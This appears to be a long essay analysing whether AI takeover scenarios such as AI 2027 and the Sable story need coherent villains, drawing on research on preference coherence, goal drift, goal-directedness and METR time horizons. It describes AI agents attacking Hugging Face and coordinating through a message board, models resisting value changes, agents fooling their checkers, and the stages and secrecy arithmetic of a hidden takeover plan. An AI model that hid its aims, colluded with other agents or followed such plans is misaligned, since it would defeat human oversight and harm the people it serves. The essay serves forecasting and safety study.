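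The study presents the growth in variance as a sign of capability, but part of the growth comes from how variance is calculated. The variance of a pass-or-fail result is p(1 − p), where p is the success rate, so it is greatest at 50%. A strong model that drops from 95% to 80% becomes more erratic only because it started high enough to move toward 50%, which raises its variance from 0.05 to 0.16. If a weak model drops from 50% to 10%, its variance falls from 0.25 to 0.09.

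The results in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026) follow a similar pattern. On tasks that involved controlling a body in a simulated or physical space, variants of GPT-5 succeeded about 93% of the time at the shortest length, then 41%, 26% and 7% as the tasks got longer. Results varied most between runs at the intermediate lengths. Claude 4 Sonnet's success rate fell faster, from 96% to 26% at the second length. Each figure comes from only three runs, so the estimates of this variation are rough.

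*ResearchGym* (2026) tested an agent on real AI research tasks and likened the wide differences in quality between its runs to the incoherence that Hägele and colleagues had reported. But the agent was consistent on the measure that mattered most to the researchers, failing to beat the existing method on the main part of a task in 14 of 15 complete runs.

A single agent on a very long task may at first grow more erratic and then fail consistently. As models improve, this happens at longer task lengths. A takeover story set a few years from now can assume an agent that is dependable on tasks up to the length it has been trained to handle, but the story needs some reason why the takeover plan fits within that length.

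All these studies compared attempts that ran separately, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face could read one another's messages. Separate agents that misunderstand a test in different ways produce variance, but if they share a message board, hundreds of them can adopt one agent's misunderstanding, as happened in July with the mistaken belief about the scorer.

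## Whether AI preferences and goals hold steady

Exam questions have right answers, so error-incoherence can't show what a model would choose when no option is correct, or whether it would keep to a goal through a long task. Researchers have tested both more directly. They measure preference coherence by asking models which of two outcomes they would rather have, and goal stability by giving a model a task and trying to distract it.

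### Preferences between outcomes

For *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as the model receiving a kayak, the model becoming a fry cook at McDonald's, an asteroid devastating the Earth, or some AIs becoming citizens of Japan. In each question, the model had to choose between two events by answering only "A" or "B". The researchers usually asked each question ten times, and used both orders because some models favour one letter.

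The researchers then looked for a utility function that fit the answers. Since a model may answer the same question differently on different tries, the function gives each outcome a bell curve of values instead of a single number. Suppose the kayak's curve centres on 1.0 and a pet parrot's on 0.4, each with a variance of 0.18. The difference between them averages 0.6, with a standard deviation of √(0.18 + 0.18) = 0.6, so the model should choose the kayak about 84% of the time. If a function like this predicts nearly all of a model's choices, the model's preferences are close to coherent.

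Across 18 open models and 5 proprietary ones, the function fitted better and circular preferences became rarer as scores on the MMLU exam rose. If a model answered at random when comparing three outcomes in pairs, a quarter of its triples would be circular, because two of the eight equally likely patterns are cycles. For the largest models, less than 1% of triples were circular.

The more capable models also came closer to valuing gambles as the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem requires, with each gamble worth the average of the values they placed on its outcomes, weighted by probability. This held even when the question didn't state the odds, as in "a Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028".

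Choosing "A" or "B" is very different from acting on a preference, so Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility a little over 60% of the time. That is much better than guessing from a long list, but a strict maximizer would name it every time.

Some of the findings fit the classic villain. Larger models were more averse to futures in which their own strongly held preferences had reversed, which resembles the goal protection that Omohundro and Bostrom predicted. Mazeika and colleagues add that this doesn't mean today's models actively resist changes to their values. Unlike the villain, more capable models also had stronger preferences against outcomes that would give an AI coercive power.

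The result about time is harder to interpret. GPT-4o chose between $1,000 now and other sums later, and its choices fitted a hyperbolic curve, in which a reward loses value quickly at first and then more slowly. Suppose a reward t months away is worth its amount divided by (1 + 0.1t). Then $1,500 in six months is worth about $940 today, so the model would take the $1,000 now. If both rewards are a year further off, they are worth about $536 and $455, so it would choose to wait for the $1,500. Once that year had passed, it would switch to the $1,000.

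Mazeika and colleagues emphasize that hyperbolic discounting gives the distant future considerable weight, which an AI would need to plan a slow takeover. But an agent that discounted this way from each new day would also keep abandoning its long-term plans when the time came to carry them out. A model could therefore have coherent preferences at every moment and still not stick to its plans.

### Changing the question

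The most widely discussed result in *Utility Engineering* was about how models value human lives in different countries. For each country, the researchers fitted a curve to how much a model valued saving different numbers of people. If saving N lives has a utility of ln N in one country and ln N − 2.3 in another, then saving ten lives in the second is worth the same as saving one in the first, because ln 10 is about 2.3. By this method, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, though it might deny that preference if asked directly.

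Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the forced choice had created the preference. They asked GPT-4o about every pairing of the same 11 countries, using two different scales. On a four-point scale with no middle option, the model again favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale, it chose "No preference" for every pair. They concluded that such answers depend largely on how the question is asked.

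Another possible explanation is that the neutral option let the model avoid stating a preference that it would reveal if forced to choose. Asking GPT-4o to choose between ten lives in one country and eleven in another would be a version of Thornley's small-bonus test, and could show whether the model was indifferent or had a preferential gap.

Khan and colleagues also gave five leading models 180 questions from international opinion surveys and changed only the presentation, for example by listing the answers in reverse. The models' answers often shifted by more than the typical difference between countries. In another experiment, models compared cover letters that differed in cultural tone. Requiring a model to give its reasons before its rating changed the results significantly on three of the six cultural traits.

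Mazeika and colleagues had run their own checks on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, translating the questions, adding typing errors, relabelling the options and burying the questions in long software logs. The fitted utilities for all the outcomes remained strongly correlated. Both sets of results can be right, because a list that includes a kayak and an asteroid strike has some easy comparisons. Someone who can't decide between two jams will still prefer either to an earthquake, so their rankings of a long list will look stable even if their choice of jam changes daily.

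The two studies therefore disagree more about which preferences to trust than about coherence. Khan and colleagues did not test whether preference cycles become rarer with scale, so their experiment does not refute that claim. It does undermine inferring a precise exchange rate from a single question format.

### What a low rate of cycles leaves out

*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), one of three studies from that year that used other tests, covered 20 models and partly confirmed the earlier trend. When the choices involved questions from the website Quora, more capable models had fewer preference cycles, with a correlation of −0.67. When the choices involved tasks from GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, the link was no longer statistically significant once the researchers excluded models that strongly favoured one position on the page. The correlation among the remaining 13 models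 was −0.25.

The researchers prefer the results for all 20 models because they count a model that always picks the first option as incoherent, whatever the reason. Mazeika and colleagues treat the same habit as a sign of indifference and average it out. They have some evidence for this, since the averaged answers gave utility functions that predicted new choices better. But how quickly coherence seems to grow depends partly on how this habit is treated.

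*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tests for a subtler inconsistency than cycles. Suppose a model follows one of two rankings each time it answers. Six times in ten it puts a hospital above a school and a school above a park. Four times in ten it puts the park first, then the hospital, then the school. Its choices would look like this:

| Comparison | How often the first option wins |
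|---|---|
| Hospital or school | 100% |
| School or park | 60% |
| Hospital or park | 60% |

The hospital beats the school, the school beats the park, and the hospital beats the park, so there is no cycle here. But a single ranking with some random noise can't produce these numbers. If the hospital is so far above the school that it always wins, and the school is slightly above the park, the hospital should always beat the park too. The study found significant violations of this kind in every combination of model and dataset it tested. Mazeika's bell curves assume a single ranking with random noise.

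A statistically significant violation can still be small, so a single utility function may remain a decent approximation. The result still matters for takeover stories, because a model that switches between several rankings depending on the situation has what Kokotajlo calls an if-else goal. Someone who learned what triggers the switch could exploit it.

*Incoherent Values?* (2026) used 100 "ladders", each with seven ordered versions of a statement. Suppose the rungs of one ladder are saving 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 people, and a model compares each rung with curing one person's blindness. A coherent model might reject the lowest rungs, but if it accepts one, it should accept every rung above it. The models' choices generally moved in the right direction as the rungs rose, but individual steps went the wrong way. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the intended order 98.2% of the time when it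 compared rungs directly, so the models weren't confused about the ladders themselves.

Overall, the evidence suggests that larger models have coherent preferences between very different outcomes and less reliable ones between similar outcomes. A takeover story may need only the first kind of preference. If an AI always prefers staying on to being switched off, its inconsistent choices between two data centres hardly matter to the plot. Coherence only between very different outcomes would be less helpful to an AI that had to strike a detailed bargain, as the American and Chinese AIs do in *AI 2027*.

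### Keeping a goal under pressure

In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) studied whether models keep to a goal over a longer period by putting them in charge of a simulated investment fund. The agent had standing instructions either to maximize profit or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Over 30 simulated quarters, it received news and emails that favoured the opposite goal, but none contained an instruction to change goals.

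The researchers compared each agent with an undisturbed copy. If the copy put 80% of its budget into suitable stocks and the pressured agent put in 60%, the drift score was 0.2. Agents told to maximize profit scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and those told to cut emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. A firmer instruction containing the phrase "one and only goal" reduced drift considerably.

Under the milder instruction, the two stronger models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted furthest from profit, with scores above 0.9. Arike and colleagues also noticed that messages worked best when they appealed to helpfulness, honesty or avoiding harm, which developers train models to value. Some of this drift may therefore come from a lasting preference overriding an assigned goal. A human fund manager who disliked pollution might likewise drift from profit without having forgotten her assignment.

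A second experiment gave the agents a temporary goal of making money until the fund reached a certain size, after which they had to switch to cutting emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks after the switch in 240 runs, even when the temporary phase had lasted 64 quarters and filled more than 90,000 tokens (word fragments). GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters. The most common failure was inaction, with agents buying the right new stocks but keeping the old ones.

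To find out why the agents drifted, Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with filler of the same length, and most of the drift disappeared. They then restored the incoming messages but replaced the agent's own past replies with nonsense, and the drift returned. The agents seemed to be copying their earlier behaviour rather than forgetting a distant instruction. Most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant, so the researchers call this evidence only suggestive.

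Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the fund experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which showed essentially no drift over 30 quarters of pressure. But when the newer models took over from GPT-4o-mini after it had already drifted, several adopted its drift. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, when allowed to reason at length, usually identified the correct goal but pursued it poorly. In the hardest version, with a temporary goal that lasted 32 quarters, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the correct goal.

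Agents that work together will often read one another's records, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did on their message board. If a weak agent drifts from its goal, the agents that read its record could drift too. A steadier agent's record might instead help others keep to their goals. Arike and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued a record that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had begun, though the differences were usually not significant.

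In another test, the researchers changed the goal in the standing instructions from profit to emissions halfway through. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning consistently kept pursuing the old goal. With extended reasoning, Sonnet usually switched. Menon and colleagues couldn't tell whether the agents that kept the old goal had failed to notice the change or had chosen to ignore it, as a hostile AI in a film would.

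The results also depended on the setting. When the task was to rank emergency room patients with the insured first, regardless of condition, most of the newer models recovered from an inherited lapse. The researchers think this may be because the task was simpler or because of the models' own preferences about whom to treat.

Making agents more stable also carries risks. Menon and colleagues point out that today's agents cannot pursue a goal steadily over a long period, which limits how well they can deceive people. An improvement that makes an agent a better fund manager would also make it better at sustained deception.

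### Whether models use the abilities they have

An agent that keeps its goal might still pursue it half-heartedly. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the extent to which a model uses its abilities to achieve a given goal:

Goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result at full ability − random result)

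One task was to build the tallest tower from two blocks, using a measuring tool that gave slightly different readings each time. Suppose random choices produce a 15 cm tower, and a model would build an 18 cm tower if it used all its skill but actually builds a 17 cm one. Its goal-directedness is (17 − 15) / (18 − 15), or about 0.67. The researchers estimated full ability by testing each part of the job separately. A weak model could score 1 by doing its best, because the score is relative to its own ability.

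Most of the eight models fell short. They measured a block many times when estimating its height was their only task, but every model took fewer measurements when the estimate was a step in building a tower. In one transcript, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take several measurements, then measured each block only once.

The models ranked similarly on all four main tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is a stable trait. This trait had little to do with skill. GPT-4o, for instance, was nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement, but did no better than the others when it also had to plan the arrangement. Encouragement in the instructions helped a little, and telling the model "your answer doesn't matter, so why bother" made it do worse.

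Everitt and colleagues tested models available in early 2025, and they acknowledge that training may have taught the models to finish quickly and answer briefly. A model that stopped measuring after one attempt might have been serving the goal of finishing quickly. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also found mixed results in a newer test. Its agent handled instrumental goals and changes that left a task equally difficult, but it was distracted by irrelevant cues that resembled goals.

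Agents can fail in a different way on much longer runs. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes Vending-Bench, in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens. Capable models made money in most runs, but every model sometimes fell into a "meltdown" loop, from which it rarely recovered. The meltdowns had no clear connection with the model's memory filling up. The survey also warns that compressing an agent's earlier history to save space can erase parts of it without notice. An AI plotting for years would have to avoid or recover from both problems.

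### How long a task a model can finish

The research organization METR produces the best-known measurements of how AI agents perform on long tasks. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then estimates the task length at which an agent's success rate falls to 50%. This length, called the model's 50% time horizon, refers to human working time, so a model with a one-hour horizon may need only minutes for a task that takes a person an hour.

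| Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | At least 16 hours |

The values up to Opus 4.5 come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). A correction in March lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives the figure for Opus 4.6. METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May and warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. In June it published figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but did not consider them robust.

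Menon and colleagues cite an earlier METR estimate that the 50% horizon had doubled every seven months since 2019, but recent growth is faster. *Time Horizon 1.1* put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, and later estimates are closer to four months.

An agent that lost track of its goal would rarely finish a long task, so the increasing length of tasks that AI agents can complete is indirect evidence that their goals are becoming more stable. Suppose a task has 200 steps, and the agent fails if it loses its way at any of them. To finish half the time, it must stay on track at each step about 99.65% of the time. For a ten-step task, 93% would be enough. An agent could also complete longer tasks by noticing its lapses and recovering.

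The 80% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds four times in five, is much shorter than the 50% horizon. METR originally estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizons at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% and 27 minutes for 80%. If the agent had the same small chance of failing in every minute of work, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon, or roughly 93 minutes. The much wider gap suggests that many failures have other causes. Some tasks are hard for the model even though a person can do them in half an hour.

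Time horizons therefore measure skill and goal stability together, so we can't tell from a failure which was missing. Even within its 80% horizon, an agent would be poorly suited to a secret plan that may get only one attempt.

### Assigned goals and a model's own goals

A ghostwriter can spend two years on a footballer's memoirs without caring about football. She has shown that she can hold a goal for two years, but she will stop if the publisher cancels the book. An AI agent that finishes a sixteen-hour task is in much the same position. Its instructions supply the goal and usually stay in its context throughout. It can see from failed checks when it has gone wrong, and it has no further work to do when the task ends.

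A goal of the model's own would have to persist without these supports. The model would pursue it unasked, return to it in unrelated tasks, and sometimes give up part of an assigned job for it. Neither the drift experiments nor METR's tasks test for this, and Arike and colleagues list the omission as a limitation. They note that language models have sometimes tried to prevent changes to their values without being told to, which hints at goals that didn't come from a prompt. The preferences that Mazeika and colleagues measured might be another hint, but the model gives up nothing by choosing between two described outcomes.

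However, a model that can hold an assigned goal through sixteen hours' worth of difficult work could presumably hold one of its own for as long. In Carlsmith's terms, time horizons are evidence about execution coherence, but they don't show whether an AI would ever want to seize power. A person who wanted power could also supply the goal, and then the AI would not need one of its own.

The measures don't all move in the same direction as models improve:

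| Measure | What it tests | Change as models become more capable |
|---|---|---|
| Cycles in stated preferences | Preference coherence | Cycles become rarer, though the trend is unclear for choices between work tasks |
| Whether one ranking explains all choices | Preference coherence | No single ranking is enough for any model tested |
| Ladders of steadily better outcomes | Preference coherence | Models get the general direction right but still contradict themselves on individual steps |
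| The same question in a new format | Preference coherence | Leading models of 2024 and early 2025 often changed their answers; the trend is untested |
| Drift under pressure | Goal stability | Newer models show almost none in the original test |
| Drift inherited from a weaker agent | Goal stability | Many newer models remain vulnerable, but GPT-5.1 resists |
| Use of available skill | Effort toward an assigned goal | Little connection with skill among models of early 2025 |
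| METR time horizon | Goal stability and skill together | Rises quickly, with a recent doubling time of about three to four months |
| Error-incoherence | Run-to-run consistency of errors | Mixed results as models grow; higher when they reason for longer |
| Outcome consistency | Run-to-run consistency of results | Only small gains in overall reliability over two years of new models |

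## Whether the coherent villain is a storytelling convenience

Current AI systems are coherent in some ways and erratic in others, but writers usually give their villains every kind of coherence. They may expect a dangerous AI to be like that, or they may find such a villain much easier to write.

Suppose the villain is an AI at a freight company that wants to find as many prime numbers as possible. Readers can understand this motive in one sentence. The writer can work out most of the AI's moves, because the search needs computers, which need money and electricity, and it ends if somebody switches the AI off. The AI has a reason to be patient and hide its aim, which creates suspense because readers know the aim and the staff don't. The story also has an obvious ending, when the AI controls so many computers that nobody can interrupt it.

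Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote *AI 2027* by repeatedly asking themselves "what would happen next". A villain with stable goals limits the plausible answers to that question. If the freight AI wanted primes one day and a new company logo the next, almost anything could follow.

Following a motive to its consequences helps forecasters as well as novelists. In jasmi.news' *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, Kokotajlo describes a war game that his team ran while preparing the scenario. Some players proposed having very capable AIs design better lie detectors, which Kokotajlo says the team hadn't been thinking about until then. American and Chinese leaders could then trust a treaty, because each side could question the other's officials every day. But the president also tested his own people for loyalty, which led to a coup and a countercoup. The players could work out these effects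 because they knew roughly what each leader wanted.

### Replacing the villain in a typical plot

In many takeover plots, the AI gathers resources, waits, coordinates with other AIs, strikes, and holds on to power. We can see which stages need a steady villain by replacing the freight AI with one that has the same abilities but wavers. It wants primes on most days, sometimes forgets about them for a week, and occasionally feels it should tell the staff everything.

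An AI with wavering goals could still gather resources. Lifland explained on the AXRP podcast why Agent-4 in *AI 2027* stays inside its company instead of escaping. The leading companies control most of the advanced chips, and the further an escaped AI spread, the more likely someone would be to notice. If it stays, people give it power because it is so useful. Within months it might be making nearly all of the company's strategic decisions, and the government might soon rely on it too. An AI with wavering goals could gain almost as much this way if it was good at its job, though it might use up those gains when its goals changed.

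Waiting is much harder for a wavering AI. The AIs in *AI 2027* are superintelligent by the end of 2027 but don't kill people until 2030. If an AI had a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving itself away each day, it would have about a 48% chance of keeping its secret for two years (0.999⁷³⁰). One confession could stop the takeover, but only if it came while people could still act on it. Lifland thinks that people in the story have already lost by the end of 2027, so the AI risks little by waiting until its factories can run without them, though he admitted that the team hadn't thought much about the exact timing.

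Coordination breaks down if the AIs' goals waver at different times, because bargains need stable goals on both sides. Lifland thought misaligned AIs from three rival companies could probably cooperate, but he wasn't sure, because it would depend on how similar their goals were. A shared record can help AIs coordinate, as the message board did for the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

A takeover strike might take only hours, so an AI that wavers from week to week could still carry it out. But the AI and all its allies would have to choose to strike at the same moment.

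How steady the AI must be to hold power depends on whether people survive. If everyone is dead, nobody can take advantage when the AI loses interest. If people survive, it may have to keep control for centuries. Lifland put the chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone at less than 50%, and said that many of his co-authors were close to 50% when they wrote *AI 2027*. He argued that keeping people alive would take very little of the AI's resources, so it might do so even if it cared about them only slightly. A story in which the AI kills everyone has a clearer ending, and its villain doesn't need to keep its goals stable for as long.

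Less dramatically, a population of wavering AIs might hold power much as human governments do. Governments often keep power for generations, even as their rulers change their minds, quarrel and die, because laws, records and officials carry on.

### Twenty steps

Small lapses add up in a short plot too, as in the 100-step plan described earlier. If the AI must complete 20 steps, a 90% chance of success at each gives it about a 12% chance overall (0.9²⁰), and a 99% chance at each gives it about 82% (0.99²⁰).

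Retrying makes up much of the difference between an unreliable AI and a reliable one. An AI that fails one time in ten will fail twice in a row only one time in a hundred, so a single retry raises its chance of success from 90% to 99%. This assumes that the AI notices the failure, is still pursuing its goal, and is no more likely to fail the second time.

Secret steps are different. If the freight AI rents computers under a false name and the payment fails, it can try another bank. If it accidentally emails its plan to the head of security, it can't try again. Suppose five of the 20 steps are like that, while the AI can retry each of the others once:

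| AI's reliability at each attempt | Retries allowed | Chance of completing all 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | None | 12% |
| 90% | One at each of 15 steps, none at the 5 secret steps | 51% |
| 90% | One at every step | 82% |
| 99% | None | 82% |

An AI that is only 90% reliable could therefore be a believable villain in a plot with few secrets, such as one where people willingly give it control. A long conspiracy needs a much more reliable villain. Lapses would probably also cluster, since an AI that has forgotten its purpose may fail several steps in a row. Retrying a minute later would then be less likely to work than retrying after someone had reminded the AI of its purpose.

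### What scenario writers say about their choices

Kokotajlo distinguishes a forecast from most fiction, which he thinks is dangerous to learn from because its authors aren't trying to represent reality correctly. His team wrote a complete version of *AI 2027* one period at a time, scrapped it and started again. According to its website, they weren't aiming for any particular ending, and about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people informed the result. The blogger Scott Alexander then rewrote it to be more engaging.

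The villain's motives were part of the forecast. Lifland told AXRP that the team used a whiteboard to work out what the AI would want at each point in the story, and why. They also wanted to explain how a muddle of drives could become a settled purpose, so they had the AI try to reconcile its drives, much as people do when they think about philosophy. This explanation could be wrong, but the writers did consider that a real AI might be muddled.

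Convenience had more influence on another part of the plot, OpenBrain's clear lead over its rivals. The team began writing in early 2024, when one company seemed to be ahead. By the time they were about to publish, the real race looked closer, but they kept the single leader because changing it would have affected the whole scenario. Lifland now thinks a close race is more likely. That would give the villain more people to win over and rival AIs to deal with.

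He also described a trap that applies to coherent villains. If there is a 3% chance each month that something very strange happens, a writer who always chooses the most likely event will never include anything strange, even though there is about a 52% chance of at least one such event within two years. Lifland thought the team should probably have included more strange events.

The same habit can make a villain too steady. If an AI has a 90% chance of staying on track at each of 20 steps, a careful forecaster who always chooses the likeliest next step will describe a flawless campaign, even though the chance of one is only about 12%. A writer can end up with such a villain without believing in coherent AI or wanting a simple plot.

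Yudkowsky and Soares are more open about simplifying. *Why did you pick this setup?*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says they chose the Sable story's setup because it is "plausible and easy to write". They set it close to the present to avoid inventing decades of technology. They expect the real future to be full of odd accidents that would make a story confusing and harder to believe, and they call their own "more plausible, and thus less realistic".

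Yudkowsky and Soares take their best example from real events. *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, another page on the site, suggests that readers wouldn't have believed a story in which the company released a pornographic anime companion and won a defence contract while its most advanced chatbot was identifying as Adolf Hitler, though much the same thing happened at Elon Musk's company xAI with its chatbot Grok. They deliberately wrote an especially slow and comprehensible takeover. They could have had Galvanic tell Sable to improve itself as much as possible, but a sudden leap to superintelligence would have seemed less plausible.

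Some of their other decisions also served the plot. According to the list of questions about the story on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* site, they made Galvanic fairly careful to give Sable a challenge, and included only one AI as smart as Sable partly because that is realistic. When the YouTube series AI in Context made a 40-minute video of the story, its makers simplified it again. *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists the book's large suite of maths problems and the several waves of its pandemic among the complications. Cuts like these change the story much less than removing an AI's lapses would, because the plan might have failed at one of them.

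### Detail and probability

In one experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman named Linda who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about social justice. Most people thought she was more likely to be a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. She can't be, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. This mistake is called the conjunction fallacy. The extra detail makes the description seem more likely because it fits Linda so well, but adding a condition can never make a description more likely.

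Compare two predictions:

- An AI takes control of a country by 2035.
- An AI that secretly wants to find prime numbers spends three years winning a government's trust, then takes control of the country by 2035.

The longer prediction covers only some of the cases that the shorter one covers, but it may seem more convincing because it explains why and how the AI takes over. A motive is especially effective at creating this illusion because it makes the other details seem to follow from one another.

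In *The "AI 2027" Scenario*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, argues that *AI 2027* is persuasive because of its narrative techniques rather than its forecasting. He notes, for example, that it describes the AIs in fairly neutral language early on and in emotional, humanlike language later. He also cites the Linda problem, in which people judge a detailed description more probable than a broader one that includes it. He supposes that the scenario depends on eight independent conditions, each with a 5% chance. The chance of all eight is then 0.05⁸, or about 4 in 100 billion.

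Assuming the conditions are independent greatly lowers the estimate. If the first had a 5% chance, but each of the others had a 50% chance once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all eight would be about 1 in 2,560, ten million times higher than if each had an independent 5% chance. Many of the conditions would be correlated, since an AI that can do research better than people can probably also write better code.

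Kokotajlo agrees with Marcus that the exact scenario is extremely unlikely. He thinks real events will have a lot in common with it, and he hopes other people will write more scenarios so that readers see a tree of possibilities. His team held a contest to encourage this but received only about 15 entries, mostly of very low quality.

Yudkowsky and Soares say in *Resources for Part II* that an outcome can be easier to predict than the path to it, because many paths can lead to the same outcome. Suppose there are 2,000 separate routes to an AI takeover, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being the one that happens. Any story about one route is almost certainly wrong, but the chance of a takeover is 20%.

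That calculation works only if there are that many routes, which a single story can't show. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticizes the book for relying on vague theory, parables and the Sable story instead of evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares answer on the website that their case rests on the arguments in the first part of the book, not on the details of the story.

Those arguments would also have to show that plenty of routes to takeover remain if the AI is incoherent. Another suggested opening for such a story comes close to describing one. AI spreads gradually through the economy and often does things that nobody quite intended, and people keep patching the problems. Then, one ordinary day, coordinated AIs become able to push humanity aside. The years before this are messy, but the final step still needs AIs that act together, which is the part a sceptic would question.

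### When a plot needs a planner

A better defence of the coherent villain is that a successful takeover requiring many steps is more likely to come from an AI that can manage many steps, even if such AIs are rare.

Suppose 100 AIs each attempt the 20-step plan. Ninety of them have a 90% chance of completing each step, and ten have a 99% chance. On average, about 11 of the less reliable AIs and 8 of the more reliable ones will succeed. The more reliable AIs make up a tenth of the group but 43% of the successes. If the plan has 40 steps, their share rises to 83%. A writer describing a long conspiracy that succeeds should therefore usually choose a coherent villain.

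This doesn't make long conspiracies likely, and it suggests that many stories leave out the failures. In the 20-step example, about 81 of the 100 attempts fail, so the first would probably fail. A realistic story might begin with several bungled attempts, some of them by weaker AIs, and the ending might depend on whether people tightened their controls or got used to news of escaped AIs.

Plots in which people give up control one decision at a time, as Christiano and Kulveit imagined, don't favour steady villains in this way.

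### Why sceptics ask for a detailed plot

The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen (2024) thinks sceptics are reasonable to want details about the dangers of superintelligence. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, he points out that Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein told President Roosevelt which materials would undergo fission and how this would lead to an explosion, rather than bringing him only a feeling about nuclear weapons. Sceptics who think the dangers of superintelligence sound like bad science fiction want a similar explanation.

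But Nielsen describes three "persuasion paradoxes" that make it hard to satisfy them:

- If a person can describe a route to catastrophe in detail, finding that route doesn't require superhuman intelligence.
- A strong enough argument that a catastrophe is coming would probably lead people to prevent it.
- The most convincing argument would be a detailed plan for causing human extinction, which sensible people hesitate to write down or share.

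A stable goal partly solves the problem of describing superhuman plans. A beginner playing a chess grandmaster can predict that he will lose, though he can't predict any of her moves, because he knows that she wants to win and will still want to win at move forty. If she might start arranging her pieces in a pretty pattern instead, he couldn't predict how the game would end. This gives forecasters a good reason to write about coherent AIs, whose victories they can predict without being as clever, but it doesn't show that dangerous AIs will be coherent.

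The coherent villain can also put readers off. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), Nielsen argues that many people doubt that a machine could escape human control, and so wrongly dismiss the whole danger from superintelligence. He thinks the basic problem is the destructive power such systems would provide, whoever controls them. A perfectly obedient AI working for a doomsday cult would also be a disaster, and the cult would supply the lasting purpose. He also criticizes some writing about these risks for confusing "narratively plausible fiction with fact".

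Both problems could affect the same story. A sceptic might ask for a concrete plot, get one with a clear villain, and then reject it because the villain seems too much like a film character.

### Stories about incoherent AI

*Advanced AI possible futures*, a set of five scenarios from the European think tank CFG, includes one about unreliable AI called "The Plateau". In it, models become smarter by 2026 but still make basic reasoning mistakes and fall for their own tricks. A shortage of data limits progress, and AI agents learn to fool the programs that check their work. Actual AI progress in 2026 has been much faster, although agents do sometimes fool their checkers. The scenario doesn't include a takeover, and a writer who wanted to add one would need to explain how such muddled AI gained power.

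A story about incoherent AIs could show things that stories about a mastermind tend to leave out. People would matter more, because they would be the ones who ignored an accident, gave the AI a second chance or connected it to the power grid to save money. The AIs could do harm while trying to help. Readers could see different copies undo one another's work, and might learn more about how an organization loses control than from watching a genius outwit it.

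If the villain were incoherent, the writer could no longer work out its next move from its motive, and readers would find it hard to tell a consequence from an author's whim. The story would also be harder to test. The website for *AI 2027* says that concrete predictions let people judge years later who was right, but almost no later event would count against a story whose AI might do anything. An incoherent AI that took power might also soon lose interest in it, which would make a poor ending unless the writer could explain why nobody takes the power back.

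Text about villains might make real AIs more like them, since models learn characters from their training data. When asked about this, Kokotajlo said that a company whose AI would take over because it was trained on *AI 2027* shouldn't trust that AI even after removing the story from the data. He compared it to finding raccoons living in the machinery of a moon rocket, where the engineers should take out the raccoons but the astronauts still shouldn't get on board.

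A writer who doesn't want to decide in advance how coherent the villain is could roll a ten-sided die at each of the 20 steps. The AI stays on track unless the roll is a one, in which case it wanders off and the writer has to decide who notices. In about seven out of eight such stories, the AI would wander off at least once.
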